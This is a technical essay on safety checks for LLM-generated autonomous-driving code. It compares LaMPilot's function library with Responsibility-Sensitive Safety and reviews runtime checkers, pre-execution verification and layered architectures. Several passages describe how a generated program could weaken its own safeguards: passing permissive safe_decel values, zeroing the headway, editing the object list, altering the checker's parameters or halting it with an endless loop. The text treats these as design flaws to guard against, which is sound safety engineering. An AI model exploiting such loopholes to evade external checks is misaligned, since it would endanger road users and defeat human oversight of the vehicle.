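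The program finishes as soon as the two cars are level, and leaves the ego vehicle in the right lane with its target speed still raised. This does no harm to the car alongside here, but if a passenger also asked to return to the left lane afterwards, a model could add `set_target_lane` directly after the second loop, when the other car is still alongside in that lane. The published program calls `is_safe_enter` before it changes lanes because the model wrote that line. If a program omits it, the only protection is whatever check `set_target_lane` or the controller makes.

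### What is_safe_enter probably tests

The conference paper gives no formula for `is_safe_enter`. The function's second argument, `safe_decel`, defaults to 5, presumably in m/s², and resembles a setting in MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"), the lane-changing rule that HighwayEnv uses alongside the IDM. MOBIL requires a lane change to be safe and to bring some advantage, such as room to accelerate. A function that serves a passenger's request needs only the safety condition, because the passenger has already given a reason to change lanes.

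MOBIL tests safety by looking at the car that would end up behind the ego vehicle in the new lane. It uses the IDM to predict that car's acceleration, ã_n, after the lane change, and requires

ã_n ≥ −b_safe

The lane change must not force the new follower to brake harder than b_safe. Farama gives b_safe a default of 2 m/s² in HighwayEnv.

If `is_safe_enter` works this way, its default limit of 5 m/s² is much more permissive than a limit of 2 m/s². Suppose the ego vehicle and the new follower are both travelling at 31.1 metres per second, and the follower is already at its desired speed. With a limit of 2 m/s², the ego vehicle may move in if the follower is at least 69 metres back, measured in the same way as d. With a limit of 5 m/s², the minimum is 44 metres, or 68 metres if the follower's current and desired speeds are both 5 metres per second higher.

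A generated program can also change the limit, which is an argument of the function. For example, a model could write `is_safe_enter(right_lane, safe_decel=8)` to make a lane change succeed in heavy traffic. Under the same interpretation, this would reduce the 44 metres to 35, unless the function rejects such values.

### Two statements about RSS

In the first version of the paper, Ma and colleagues wrote that the control functions implement "proper responses". If they meant the term as RSS defines it, the functions would have to calculate the longitudinal and lateral safe distances and record when each was violated.

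In the conference version, Ma and colleagues make the weaker claim that the concept of RSS inspired them to include "safety heuristics" in the functions "to minimize risks". A system can take inspiration from RSS without calculating any of its distances, and the paper gives no RSS formula and no values for the response time or the braking rates. They also describe RSS as ensuring that the system will not issue a command that would lead to an accident. This is broader than what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved, because their result depends on how other drivers behave.

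The conference version makes stronger claims elsewhere, describing two layers of safety. The language model assesses whether an instruction is safe in the current traffic and can propose something safer. The functions also contain "hard safety constraints" that hold "regardless of the LLM's output", in case the model misses a danger. Ma and colleagues likewise write on the project page that "safety criteria are loaded into the APIs", meaning the functions.

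Calling the constraints hard is a much stronger claim than calling them heuristics, but the paper does not list them or prove that the functions enforce them. Generated programs also had a few collisions in the paper's tests. A collision alone does not show that a car broke RSS, because another driver might have been responsible, and the paper reports how often collisions happened but not who caused them.

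## Where the functions depart from the formal rules

An appendix to the first version of Ma and colleagues' paper contains the documentation that the language model receives. It gives each function's name, its inputs and a line or two about what it does, which is enough to compare the functions with the five RSS rules. In the table, "documented" means the description states the behaviour, and "inferred" means the behaviour was concluded from the description's wording, the lack of a function for it, or HighwayEnv's code. LaMPilot's own code may contain checks that the documentation leaves out.

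| RSS rule | What LaMPilot's functions do | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following distance | `autopilot` follows the IDM, which has no response time and no worst-case braking | Approximated | Use of the IDM documented, numbers inferred from HighwayEnv |
| Cutting in | `is_safe_enter` tests a lane change against a braking limit | Distance along the lane approximated, distance to the side absent | Limit documented, test inferred |
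| Right of way | `autopilot` stops at stop signs and red lights, and the generated program determines when to go | Stopping computed, priority absent | Stopping documented, absence inferred |
| Limited visibility | No function reports hidden areas | Absent | Inferred |
| Evasion | `autopilot` brakes for the vehicle ahead, and no function plans a way out | Braking approximated, steering absent | Inferred |

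The IDM's target gap is meant to be comfortable in ordinary traffic, whereas the RSS distance is calculated for the worst case. When both cars are travelling at v metres per second, the IDM's target gap is 5 + 1.5v metres with HighwayEnv's default settings, and RSS requires v²/16 + 0.75v + 0.4 metres with the values of the first worked example. The two distances are equal at about 16.5 metres per second, or 59 km/h. At lower speeds, as in town, the IDM's target gap is longer than RSS requires, but at 31.1 metres per second it is 52 metres, while RSS requires 84.

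These distances run from bumper to bumper, as they do in RSS and in *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*. HighwayEnv seems to measure from centre to centre, because Farama adds a car length to the distance cars keep in a traffic jam. Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* sets that length at 5 metres, so two cars at a HighwayEnv distance of 44.9 metres would have 39.9 metres between their bumpers.

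The autopilot probably fulfils two smaller RSS duties without special provision. The first is that a front car must not brake harder than 8 m/s² when another is too close behind, and HighwayEnv limits braking to 6 m/s². The second is that a stopped car must not set off while it is too close to the one in front. The IDM keeps it still until there are 5 metres free, which is more than the 3.3 metres RSS requires even with Intel's cautious values.

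For cutting in, the documentation describes `safe_decel` as the hardest braking acceptable for "both the ego vehicle and the rear vehicle" in the new lane, so the function probably checks both the ego vehicle's braking behind its new leader and the new follower's braking. HighwayEnv's lane-changing code makes the same two checks for a car with a planned route. If so, the function requires a follower travelling at the ego vehicle's speed of 31.1 metres per second to be about 39 metres behind, measured bumper to bumper. RSS requires 84 metres with the first set of values, 160 if the follower is a human driver with a response time of 2 seconds, and 20 if both cars respond within half a second and brake at 8 m/s².

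No function returns a sideways distance or speed, so a generated program can determine which lane a neighbouring car is in but not whether it is drifting across the line. The documentation also mentions no record of when each distance became unsafe. Without one, a program cannot determine which of two cars has to respond.

The generated code must handle more at junctions than on the open road. After the autopilot has stopped at a sign or a red light, the program calls `recover_from_stop` to drive on, but the function's description mentions no check of the cross traffic or the light. `is_safe_enter` covers only an adjacent lane. A program can list the crossing lanes, look for vehicles in them and read their speeds, so a language model could write its own test of arrival times, like the one in RSS. That test would have to work without information about who has priority, because no function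 provides it.

The perception functions return `None` when they find no vehicle, so a program cannot distinguish an empty lane from one hidden by a lorry, although RSS treats the two differently. This hardly matters in the simulator, because the functions have access to every vehicle's true position.

### Two published scenes

Ma and colleagues have published two scene descriptions with full figures. The table compares them with the distances RSS requires for a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s².

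| | First version of the paper | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 31.3 m/s | 31.1 m/s |
| Speed of the car in front | 22.1 m/s | 31.1 m/s |
| Distance between them | 25.7 m | 44.9 m |
| RSS, rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and front car at 8 | 116 m | 84 m |
| RSS, both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 51 m | 20 m |
| IDM's desired distance, HighwayEnv defaults | 94 m | 57 m |

In the scene from the first version, the ego vehicle covers 15.9 metres during the response time and reaches 32.3 metres per second. It then needs 130.4 metres to stop at 4 m/s², while the front car needs 30.5 metres. The required gap is therefore 116 metres, more than four times the actual gap. Braking at 8 m/s² reduces the requirement to 51 metres, still twice the actual gap. The scene is dangerous from the first moment under either assumption, so the proof that compliant cars never collide does not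 apply, since it requires a safe starting moment.

A faster response would not help, because the ego vehicle would need 30.7 metres even if it braked at 8 m/s² at the same instant as the front car. But the time to collision is 2.8 seconds, which is above the 2-second safety margin in LaMPilot's benchmark.

A crash is still unlikely if the front car keeps its speed. The gap is so far below the IDM's desired 94 metres that the autopilot would brake at HighwayEnv's limit of 6 m/s². This would remove the speed difference in 1.5 seconds, and the gap would shrink by 7 metres in that time. The autopilot would brake just as hard if a program had raised the target speed or set the time headway to zero. But if the front car braked harder than about 4.4 m/s², the ego vehicle would hit it.

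RSS cannot assign responsibility for this situation from the description alone, because the description contains no history to show which distance became unsafe last.

Whether the situation in the conference version's scene is dangerous depends on the braking values. The 44.9 metres are enough once the ego vehicle can guarantee braking at about 5.8 m/s². At 6 m/s², the hardest braking that HighwayEnv allows, the safe distance is 41.2 metres. The scene would then pass if the 44.9 metres are measured between the bumpers. It would fail if they are measured between the vehicles' centres, because the distance between the bumpers is then only 39.9 metres. Anyone who says whether LaMPilot's scenes satisfy RSS therefore has to state the braking values and how the simulator measures distance.

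The default range of `detect_front_vehicle_in`, 100 metres, can also be shorter than the safe distance RSS requires. At the speeds in the first version's scene, a car 105 metres ahead is already too close under RSS, but a program using the default range would not detect it.

### Settings that the program can change

RSS leaves its parameters for regulators to set, but in LaMPilot the generated program can change some of the values its own safety depends on. As far as the documentation shows, `set_desired_time_headway` and the `safe_decel` argument of `is_safe_enter` both accept any number.

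A program needs to control the headway because about a quarter of the instructions in LaMPilot's dataset concern distance. This control is risky because no minimum headway is documented. At 31.1 metres per second, a headway below roughly half a second brings the IDM's desired gap under 20 metres, the distance that RSS requires even if both cars brake at 8 m/s². With a headway of zero, the desired gap is 5 metres.

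The `safe_decel` argument is harder to justify. It describes how hard another driver can brake, which a language model cannot determine. If the function compares predicted braking with this limit, a value of 100 m/s² would allow the ego vehicle to pull in less than 5 metres ahead of an equally fast car, even though no car can brake that hard.

A model trying to be helpful could loosen these settings. Cui and colleagues see the ability of generated code to turn a vague word such as "hurry" into exact numbers as a strength, and give the example of a higher target speed. A shorter headway or a more permissive lane check would serve a passenger in a hurry just as well.

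Better functions would close this gap completely, and RSS already specifies what they should do. `set_desired_time_headway` could calculate the safe distance at the current speeds and reject only headways that would bring the car closer than that. `is_safe_enter` could drop its second argument and use fixed values. However, the headway limit would overrule some ordinary programs as well as careless ones. In the conference version's scene, the safe distance of 84 metres is a headway of 2.7 seconds, so the function would reject LaMPilot's own default of 1.5 seconds.

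### Checks that go out of date

According to the documentation, the result of `is_safe_enter` applies to the current position "now". The published overtaking program uses the result properly because it sets the target lane in the same simulation step, but other programs don't have to. Suppose a car in the next lane is 70 metres back and approaching at 5 metres per second. On the interpretation above, and measuring as HighwayEnv does, the function requires about 68 metres and returns true. If the program then warns the passenger and waits four seconds before changing lanes, the gap will have shrunk to 50 metres and the earlier result will no longer hold.

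Some programs may not check at all. To explain how instructions become actions, Ma and colleagues use the request "Make a right lane change" and give this program:

`set_target_lane(get_right_lane(ego))`

It contains no call to `is_safe_enter`. The documentation for `set_target_lane` is one example call, which doesn't show a language model whether the function makes its own check.

Traffic can also change during the lane change. Even if LaMPilot leaves HighwayEnv's automatic lane-changing routine on, that routine does not abort a lane change in response to a vehicle approaching from behind.

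A better `set_target_lane` could solve all three problems by testing the lane before it moves the car and again at every step until the car has arrived. Its response to a failed test would need to follow RSS closely. If the ego vehicle loses the safe distance to the side while another car is already too close along the lane, the ego vehicle has to stop moving towards that car. It should not automatically return to its old lane, where another vehicle may have taken its place. If the ego vehicle had moved in front of the other car at a safe distance and that car then came too close, the other driver would have to brake. A function that only repeated the original test would abandon lane changes that RSS allows.

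Some newer systems try to predict the outcome of an action before taking it. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) presents a language-guided driving agent in which a second model forecasts the outcome of each possible action, including how other vehicles would react. Such a forecast helps when a lane is about to fill up, but in simulation the second model missed 5 per cent of the dangerous actions. The forecasts also include no estimate of uncertainty, and the paper leaves to future work a hard filter that would block every action with a predicted collision.

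### Speed limits and leftover settings

The overtaking program sets a target speed of one and a half times the other car's speed, which is 46.7 metres per second in the example. No distance rule in RSS forbids this. At that speed, RSS requires a gap of 172 metres behind an equally fast car, and it requires nothing on an empty road. The closest RSS comes to a speed limit is its rule that a car must not emerge from a hidden place faster than others are entitled to expect.

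Where a lane has no speed limit, HighwayEnv's default top speed of 40 metres per second, or 144 km/h, would still keep the ego vehicle below its target of 168 km/h. A more careful program could hardly do better, because no documented function returns the speed limit. Cui and colleagues put traffic rules in the system message, a standing text that the model receives before each request. This may make the model more likely to set a legal speed, but it cannot prevent the model from setting an illegal one.

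The program also recalculates the target at every step. If the other driver speeds up to 35 metres per second, the target rises to 52.5, so a driver who resists being overtaken ends up racing the ego vehicle.

The program leaves the raised target speed in place when it ends, and the documentation mentions no automatic reset. The leftover speed helps in the benchmark, which counts overtaking as complete only when the ego vehicle is ahead by a set distance, but it can interfere with the next request. Suppose the passenger now asks the car to slow down by 5 metres per second, and the model writes Ma and colleagues' one-line program for this. The target falls from 46.7 to 41.7 metres per second, which is still above the simulator's top speed, so the car would not slow down. Each published program looks reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when one runs after the other. A shortened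 time headway could persist in the same way.

Better functions can fix both problems. `set_target_speed` could apply the legal limit, and the system could restore every setting when a program ends unless the passenger asked for a lasting change. RSS would not help with either fix, because it contains no traffic code and no concept of a finished request.

The same is true of rules about which lanes a car may use. The scene description in the first version identifies the right-most lane as an emergency lane. The language model can read this, but no documented function gives a program that information. A program that overtakes on the right could therefore move the ego vehicle into the emergency lane and still comply with RSS, as long as it kept enough distance from every other vehicle.

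### Waiting for a gap that never comes

The first loop of the overtaking program runs until `is_safe_enter` returns true, which may never happen in steady traffic. If a car in the right lane is slightly ahead of the ego vehicle and every car is travelling at the same speed, their relative positions don't change and the check returns false at every step, even if the lane is empty behind that car. A human driver would drop back a little and pull in behind it, but the program only calls the autopilot, which keeps following the car in front. A human driver would also indicate, and somebody might make room, but the documentation lists no function for the indicators.

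The benchmark's 60-second limit cuts such a wait short. On a real road, the loop could run for the rest of the journey, and if a gap opened 20 minutes later, the car would carry out a request the passenger had forgotten.

A function that waited for a gap, adjusted the car's speed to reach one and gave up after a set time would deal with most of this, but RSS does not require any of these steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted rules that allow a car to make progress, but they leave making progress to the driving policy, which might score each action by how well it keeps the car on its route and at its desired speed. A car that never changes lanes still complies with RSS, even when the rules permit a change.

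### Safe programs that do the wrong thing

The overtaking program can fail badly without breaking any RSS rule. Suppose the car in front has broken down 90 metres ahead and the passenger asks to go around it. The right lane is clear, so the program sets it as the target lane. It then sets the target speed to one and a half times the other car's speed, which is zero. The autopilot brakes at 6 m/s² and stops the ego vehicle after about 81 metres, just short of the broken-down car. Because the other car is still ahead, the second loop keeps running and the target speed stays at zero, leaving the ego vehicle stationary on a highway. It has hit nothing, and because it braked within the permitted limit, drivers behind who keep a safe distance have room to stop.

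Smaller errors are probably more common. A passenger who asks for a gap of 20 metres at 31.1 metres per second might get a program that divides the distance by the speed and sets a headway of 0.64 seconds. With HighwayEnv's defaults, the IDM adds a fixed 10 metres, so the desired distance is 30 metres by the simulator's measure. The larger gap is safer, but it isn't what the passenger asked for, and it will change whenever the traffic speeds up or slows down.

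Better functions can prevent some of these mistakes. A function that accepted a distance in metres would remove the need for the division, and one that overtook a named vehicle could handle a stationary vehicle. The benchmark can also test whether a program succeeded, for example by checking after a lane change that the car is in the target lane and pointing along it. But people wrote the criteria for each scene in advance, and the language model receives only the instruction. When a passenger makes a new request on the road, no such criteria exist. RSS doesn't supply them either, because its rules refer to the positions and movements of road users, not to what a passenger wanted.

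### Heuristics in an add-on module

Ma and colleagues could answer much of this comparison by noting that their conference version presents LaMPilot as an add-on module whose checks are heuristics. A rule missing from the module would then not necessarily be a defect, because the underlying system can supply it.

The reply is convincing for hidden road users and evasive manoeuvres. A self-driving car has to handle both whether or not a language model is involved, so building a second solution into a function library would make little sense. The reply is weaker for the settings. If the underlying system takes its headway and target speed from the generated program, the program can reduce the protection the system was supposed to provide. The same paper also promises hard safety constraints that hold whatever the language model writes, but if `is_safe_enter` accepts any value for `safe_decel`,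 a program can switch off most of that check with one argument.

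## Enforcing the rules outside the generated program

A generated program cannot loosen a check it cannot access. An RSS checker is a separate component between the driving software and the actuators (steering, throttle and brakes). It computes the proper response from the surrounding traffic and changes any command that would violate that response. In a system like LaMPilot, the autopilot's commands would reach the car only through the checker. The checker uses its own values for response time and braking rates, so a program that sets `safe_decel` to 100 has no effect on it.

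### What the checker does at each step

This pseudocode covers a road whose lanes all follow the same course:

```
fixed:   response time ρ, acceleration and braking limits
memory:  t_long[u] and t_lat[u] for each road user u, empty at first

at every step, at time t:
    limits = the car's normal acceleration limits

    for each road user u in the object list:
        if the longitudinal distance to u is safe:  clear t_long[u]
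        else if t_long[u] is empty:                 t_long[u] = t
        if the lateral distance to u is safe:       clear t_lat[u]
        else if t_lat[u] is empty:                  t_lat[u] = t

        if t_long[u] and t_lat[u] are both set:     # dangerous situation
            t_b = max(t_long[u], t_lat[u])          # danger threshold time
            if t - t_b < ρ:
                apply the limits for the response time
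            else:
                if t_long[u] == t_b:  apply the longitudinal response to u
                if t_lat[u] == t_b:   apply the lateral response to u

    command = the autopilot's latest command, or braking if none arrived
    send the command to the actuators, clamped to limits
```

Applying a response narrows `limits` to the accelerations that also satisfy that response, so only accelerations that satisfy every response remain after the loop. Clamping a command replaces it with the nearest permitted value. For example, if the car has to brake at 4 m/s² or harder and the autopilot commands braking at 1 m/s², the car brakes at 4 m/s². A command to brake at 6 m/s² passes unchanged.

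The checker stores the two times because LaMPilot's documented functions do not record them. At a junction, it would also need the extra inputs described earlier. A real checker would have to order braking slightly earlier than the pseudocode does, because brakes take a moment to engage and must be working when the response time ends.

### Why the program's content stops mattering

When no situation is dangerous, the car still has room to complete its proper response. Whatever command the program issues next, the situation either stays safe or becomes dangerous with that room still available. Once a situation becomes dangerous, the checker keeps every command within the proper response until the danger ends. The car therefore always complies with RSS, and what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved about compliant cars applies to it.

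This argument does not depend on the text of the program. A program that called functions at random would also comply, although the car might never reach its destination. The KeYmaera X monitors of Strauss and Mitsch rest on the same reasoning for a single lane.

Intel's *Overview*, part of the documentation for its RSS library, puts the argument more strongly, claiming that no valid action of the driving policy can make a safe state unsafe, because the safe distance already allows for the worst action. In fact, a program can drive the car past the safe distance, but it cannot use up the room left for the response. Intel also makes the same broad promise about accidents as the one in the LaMPilot paper, but says further down the page that if other road users behave erratically, RSS aims only to ensure that the ego vehicle is not to blame.

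The argument depends, among other things, on a complete object list, because a road user missing from the list produces no limits, however close it is. Sensing errors can leave road users off the list, and so could a generated program with permission to edit it.

The checker must also run at every step, whatever the program does. LaMPilot's programs can import other code by default, so a program running in the same process as the checker could change the checker's parameters. An endless loop in the program could also stop both. The checker therefore needs its own process, preferably on its own computer, and a default command for when the program sends none.

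Finally, the car must start from a safe situation. The overtaking example fails this condition with the first set of parameter values, since its 44.9-metre gap is shorter than the safe distance of 84 metres. The longitudinal and lateral distances are both unsafe at the checker's first step, so it can't determine which became unsafe last. The pseudocode then applies both responses, so the car must brake and stay in its lane.

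In this case the drawback is small. The autopilot is already braking gently, and after half a second the checker raises the braking to 4 m/s². About a second later, the ego vehicle has slowed from 31.1 to 26.5 m/s and the gap has grown to 48 metres, which is safe at the new speeds, so the lane change can go ahead. But if the front car had braked at 8 m/s² during the first moments, the checker could not have guaranteed that the ego vehicle would stop in time.

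Mobileye's *RSS Explained* calls the rules technology-neutral and compatible with any automated driving system. The argument above supports this claim for driving policies written by language models, as long as the surrounding system meets the conditions.

### Intel's library and the CARLA simulator

Intel published an open C++ implementation of such a checker, called ad-rss-lib. Intel's *RSS System Architecture Overview* places it beside the planning stage in a "Doer-Checker" arrangement. The planner proposes commands, and the library independently calculates limits from its own copy of the sensor data. It outputs these limits as three ranges of permitted acceleration, one along the lane, one to the left and one to the right.

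The library does the same work as the pseudocode, but instead of two times, it stores the last non-dangerous state for each pair of vehicles. That state shows which distance became unsafe last. Intel's *FAQ* therefore warns integrators, the engineers who build the library into a car, never to delete the checker object between steps, because a new one would not have these stored states.

Much of what the guarantee depends on is outside the library. Intel's *Design for Security* makes integrators responsible for ensuring that the object list is correct, for how often the checker runs and for keeping its delay shorter than one control cycle. The parameters are properties of each vehicle in the input, so the software that prepares the input controls them. Integrators also have to write the clamp themselves, because Intel considers a generic version impossible when every car represents its commands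 differently.

The library can also return a failure flag instead of limits, if the road description is inconsistent or a speed lies outside the accepted range. A car that treated this flag as "no restrictions" would lose its protection just when its data had gone wrong. It would be safer to keep the previous limits for a moment and then brake.

Intel says that it intends the library for researchers, and that the automated tests cover every method and 80 per cent of the branches in the code. This is good practice for research software, but it doesn't guarantee that the code applies the proved rules correctly. According to the project's home page, *C++ Library for Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, Intel has stopped maintaining the library and archived it on 7 August 2025, so anyone who builds on it now has to fix its bugs without Intel's help.

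The easiest place to try the library is CARLA. CARLA's *RSS* describes an `RssSensor` that runs Intel's checks and an `RssRestrictor` that, if the user switches it on, changes the throttle, brake and steering. The restrictor responds to sideways danger by steering back towards the direction of the lane. According to CARLA's documentation, the simulated car may not achieve the required accelerations, because of its physics and the crude controls. The proof assumes that the car achieves them, so a crash in CARLA with the restrictor switched on would not by itself show an error in the rules.

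### Clamping or rejecting

A checker that finds an unsafe command can clamp it, as above, or reject it and use something else. Clamping always produces a command immediately, because the RSS limits never contradict one another. A system that rejects commands needs a fallback manoeuvre ready at every moment, because a language model that takes several seconds to reply can't supply a replacement while the car is moving. DrivingBench (Ramabadran et al.) also clamps unsafe commands.

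Clamping can turn a sensible plan into an unintended one. If a car in the next lane comes too close during a lane change, the checker may stop the ego vehicle's sideways movement, leaving it straddling the line. With the published overtaking program, the autopilot can finish the move later because the target lane stays set. A program that allowed four seconds for the lane change and then set a new target might leave the move unfinished.

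Clamping can also cause repeated braking. Suppose an earlier program has left the target speed at 46.7 metres per second and the ego vehicle catches up with a car travelling at 31.1. With HighwayEnv's default settings, the IDM would settle about 58 metres behind it, measured between the bumpers, but the safe distance is 84. The autopilot would close the gap, the checker would brake at 4 m/s² until the distance was safe, and the autopilot would then speed up again. Although each intervention would be correct, the repeated braking and acceleration would make the passengers feel sick.

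The autopilot and the checker should use the same safe distance. In the *FAQ*, Intel suggests feeding the check results back to the planner, and notes that Baidu's self-driving software, Apollo, uses the library inside its planning module. An autopilot that aimed for more than 84 metres would rarely trigger the checker. The separate checker would still be necessary, because a generated program may be able to change the autopilot's settings.

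*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a filter that intervened more gently while supervising a human pilot in an F-16 jet. It passed safe commands through unchanged and otherwise blended them with a backup manoeuvre, gradually taking control away from the pilot. The jet stayed within its limits on altitude, area and g-force even when the pilot deliberately gave unsafe commands. A filter that intervenes gradually must start before the limit is reached. The pseudocode starts only after the safe distance is gone, so a smoother version for cars would need a larger distance. With the gradual braking described earlier, the increase was about 7 metres at 30 metres per second.

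It makes more sense to reject a program before it starts, because the car is still on its ordinary autopilot, there is time to ask the language model for another program, and the passenger can learn why the first one was unsuitable.

### Checking a program before it runs

In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) check generated robot programs against written rules. They convert each program into an automaton, a diagram of its possible states and the steps between them. They combine this with a model of the surroundings in which any true-or-false observation can follow any other. A model checker then searches every possible path for one that breaks a rule.

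In one test, a small wheeled robot had to turn right at a junction. The rule was that it must never send a driving command in the step after it sees a pedestrian. GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs, and the second passed model checking. The first stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The model checker found that this broke the rule if a second pedestrian arrived in the meantime. Trial runs could easily have missed this fault, because it appears only when the second pedestrian arrives in that interval.

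The same method could catch some of the faults in LaMPilot programs. A rule could forbid `set_target_lane` unless `is_safe_enter` had just returned true. The one-line program for "Make a right lane change" would break this rule, and so would a program that checked the lane, waited four seconds and then moved. But the method uses only true-or-false observations. It would miss a headway of zero unless someone had defined an observation for it, and it depends on `is_safe_enter` giving the right answer.

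Yang and colleagues also want to avoid checking long programs from scratch. Under their theorem, verified programs remain safe when joined together if the step from one program to the next never breaks a rule. This condition is needed because two programs that each obey the pedestrian rule can break it when joined, for example if the first ends just as a pedestrian appears and the second begins by driving off.

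Even with that condition, the theorem is too general. For example, a rule might forbid overtaking after a no-overtaking sign. If the car passes the sign under the first program and overtakes under the second, each program obeys the rule on its own, and so does the step between them, but the combined drive breaks it. The proof checks each program and the step between them separately, which is enough only when a rule concerns a single step or two consecutive steps. All seven rules in the experiments are of this kind, but RSS is not, because its response depends on which distance became unsafe last, possibly many steps earlier.

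The verified programs also served as training data. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the model was over 50 per cent more likely to write driving programs that obeyed the rules, and its compliance rate came close to 100 per cent. The average improvement on other robots and tasks was 30 per cent. On the driving tasks, giving the original model one worked example in the prompt helped about as much as fine-tuning.

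*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) checks step-by-step plans instead of code. A language model translates rules from plain English into formal logic, and a human expert reviews the translation. Software then tests each plan and reports any violation to the model, such as a route that visits city B before city A. The model tries again until a plan passes or it runs out of attempts. In one toy-block puzzle, the first plan put a block on top of another that was already covered, and the second plan passed.

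Xu and colleagues guarantee that any plan their planner outputs meets the formal rules, but not that it will output one. The expert's review is practical for RSS because its rules stay the same for every journey, but no expert will be on hand to formalise a passenger's new request. A larger obstacle is the planner's assumption that each action has one known result. This is reasonable for a robot placing blocks, but not for driving, where the driver in the next lane may speed up.

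These weaknesses are common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that the formal rules may be wrong, that verification may rely on an inaccurate model of the world, and that blocking individual unsafe actions may still leave the whole task unsafe. A check before the program runs is therefore useful alongside an RSS checker but is a poor replacement for it.

### Filtering decisions while the car drives

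Other systems use the language model during the drive and test each of its decisions before the car acts on it. In *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (2023), the model proposes a lane, and a conventional controller tries to plan a movement that respects the car's physical limits and safety constraints. The proposal passes if the controller finds one; otherwise, the model receives that result and reconsiders. If no proposal works, a fail-safe mode takes over and keeps a minimum distance. The researchers tested this in HighwayEnv, and they criticise an earlier system there for a safety rule that ignores vehicle dynamics. The same criticism would apply to any lane check based only on distances.

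*SanDRA* applies a stricter test. The language model ranks three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane", and the system translates each pair into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Reachability analysis then calculates a region that contains every position and speed the car could reach while carrying out the actions and avoiding other vehicles. If the region becomes empty at any step, the car cannot carry out the actions safely, and the system tries the next pair. If all three fail, it uses a fail-safe trajectory.

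In one German street scene, the user told the car to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane, and its second was to enter that lane at a steady speed. Both led to collisions in the analysis. The third choice, to slow down and stay in its current lane, avoided collisions but failed once the analysis included traffic rules, because the car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The car therefore had to use its fail-safe trajectory.

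The researchers compared several versions with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check, in HighwayEnv. Some versions considered only the most likely movements of other vehicles, and others considered all the movements those vehicles could legally make. Each version had 30 six-second runs in each of three traffic settings: four lanes, four lanes with denser traffic, and five lanes with denser traffic. The table gives the results in that order, and the distances include only completed runs.

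| Version | Runs without a collision (%) | Distance travelled (m) | Steps under the fail-safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93, 53, 77 | 117, 95, 102 | none |
| SanDRA, likely movements | 83, 73, 83 | 114, 94, 99 | 7, 7, 7 |
| SanDRA, likely movements and traffic rules | 100, 97, 100 | 84, 68, 73 | 25, 25, 26 |
| SanDRA, all legal movements | 100, 100, 100 | 114, 89, 86 | 4, 7, 8 |
| SanDRA, all legal movements and traffic rules | 100, 100, 100 | 86, 70, 72 | 26, 27, 26 |

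Once the analysis considered all legal movements, no collisions remained for the traffic rules to prevent. Adding the rules cut the distance travelled by between 16 and 25 per cent, but the car kept the legal safe distance for about 28 of the 30 steps, up from between 20 and 25. Keeping that distance protects against dangers that may not arise in six seconds of simulated traffic, so the collision figures alone can't show whether the extra braking was unnecessary.

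The test also exaggerates this drawback. Most runs began with the ego vehicle too close to the car in front, so it spent the first steps in emergency braking. On a longer drive, this initial braking would still happen only once. Driving was not smooth without the traffic rules either. In the least crowded setting, the version that considered all legal movements obeyed the rule against braking abruptly without reason for only 16 of 30 steps, compared with 24 for DiLu.

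This kind of check is fast enough to use. The safety analysis took 0.03 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to make a decision. Checking all 12 possible pairs of actions was also quicker than waiting for the model. A car could therefore find the safe actions without a language model and use one only to choose which of them best suits the passenger.

If the first manoeuvre is unsafe, *SanDRA* can look for a different one, whereas an RSS checker can only restrict the manoeuvre in progress. *SanDRA* needs a map and predictions of other vehicles' movements to find an alternative. The two could work together, with *SanDRA* choosing the manoeuvre and the checker limiting each acceleration.

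### Are three layers necessary?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check is enough for a system that acts on a language model's plans. They divide safety into three questions: whether the plan matches the user's intentions and the applicable policies, whether the system is in conditions for which it is certified, and whether the machine can carry out the movement safely. The information for the first is available before the system observes the world, for the second once it has estimated the state of its surroundings, and for the third only while it moves. They conclude that each question needs its own independently certified layer.

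An RSS checker can't detect that a passenger wanted to pass a broken-down car rather than stop behind it, or that the rightmost lane is for emergencies. A check before the program starts can't predict that another driver will brake ten seconds later.

The argument doesn't show that the three kinds of check need three separate components. Early information remains available, so one component that ran throughout the journey could answer all three questions, each at the right time. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a component would merely rebuild the three stages inside itself. If so, their claim is only that the checks must happen at three different times, which is hard to dispute. The better reasons for separation are practical, since a small checker is easier to prove correct and a generated program can't interfere with it.

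Their layers form a chain in which each guarantee becomes the assumption of the next. If the layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three work is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

Three layers that are each 99.9 per cent reliable give an overall reliability of 99.7 per cent. That might be acceptable for carrying out a passenger's wishes, but it falls far short of the target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, and a layer that has to interpret everyday language is unlikely to get much closer.

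An RSS checker's guarantee about collisions does not depend on the weakest part of this chain, because it holds even if the program misrepresents what the passenger meant or has passed no earlier check. The guarantee does depend on the second layer, because a braking rate of 4 m/s² is a safe assumption only on a road where the tyres can achieve it.

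## What tests of generated driving code have found

Researchers have tested generated driving programs almost entirely in simulation, mostly by counting how many finish their task. In LaMPilot's benchmark, LaMPilot-Bench, programs control the vehicle by calling a fixed set of functions that LaMPilot provides. Its results date from late 2023, and the models tested are long out of date.

### LaMPilot-Bench

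The benchmark contains 4,900 scenes, 3,400 on highways and 1,500 at intersections. Each has an instruction, a starting state for the simulator and criteria for success. About half the instructions concern speed or distance, 30 per cent routes through intersections, 8 per cent lane changes and 8 per cent overtaking. Ma and colleagues set aside 500 scenes for testing and gave each run 60 seconds.

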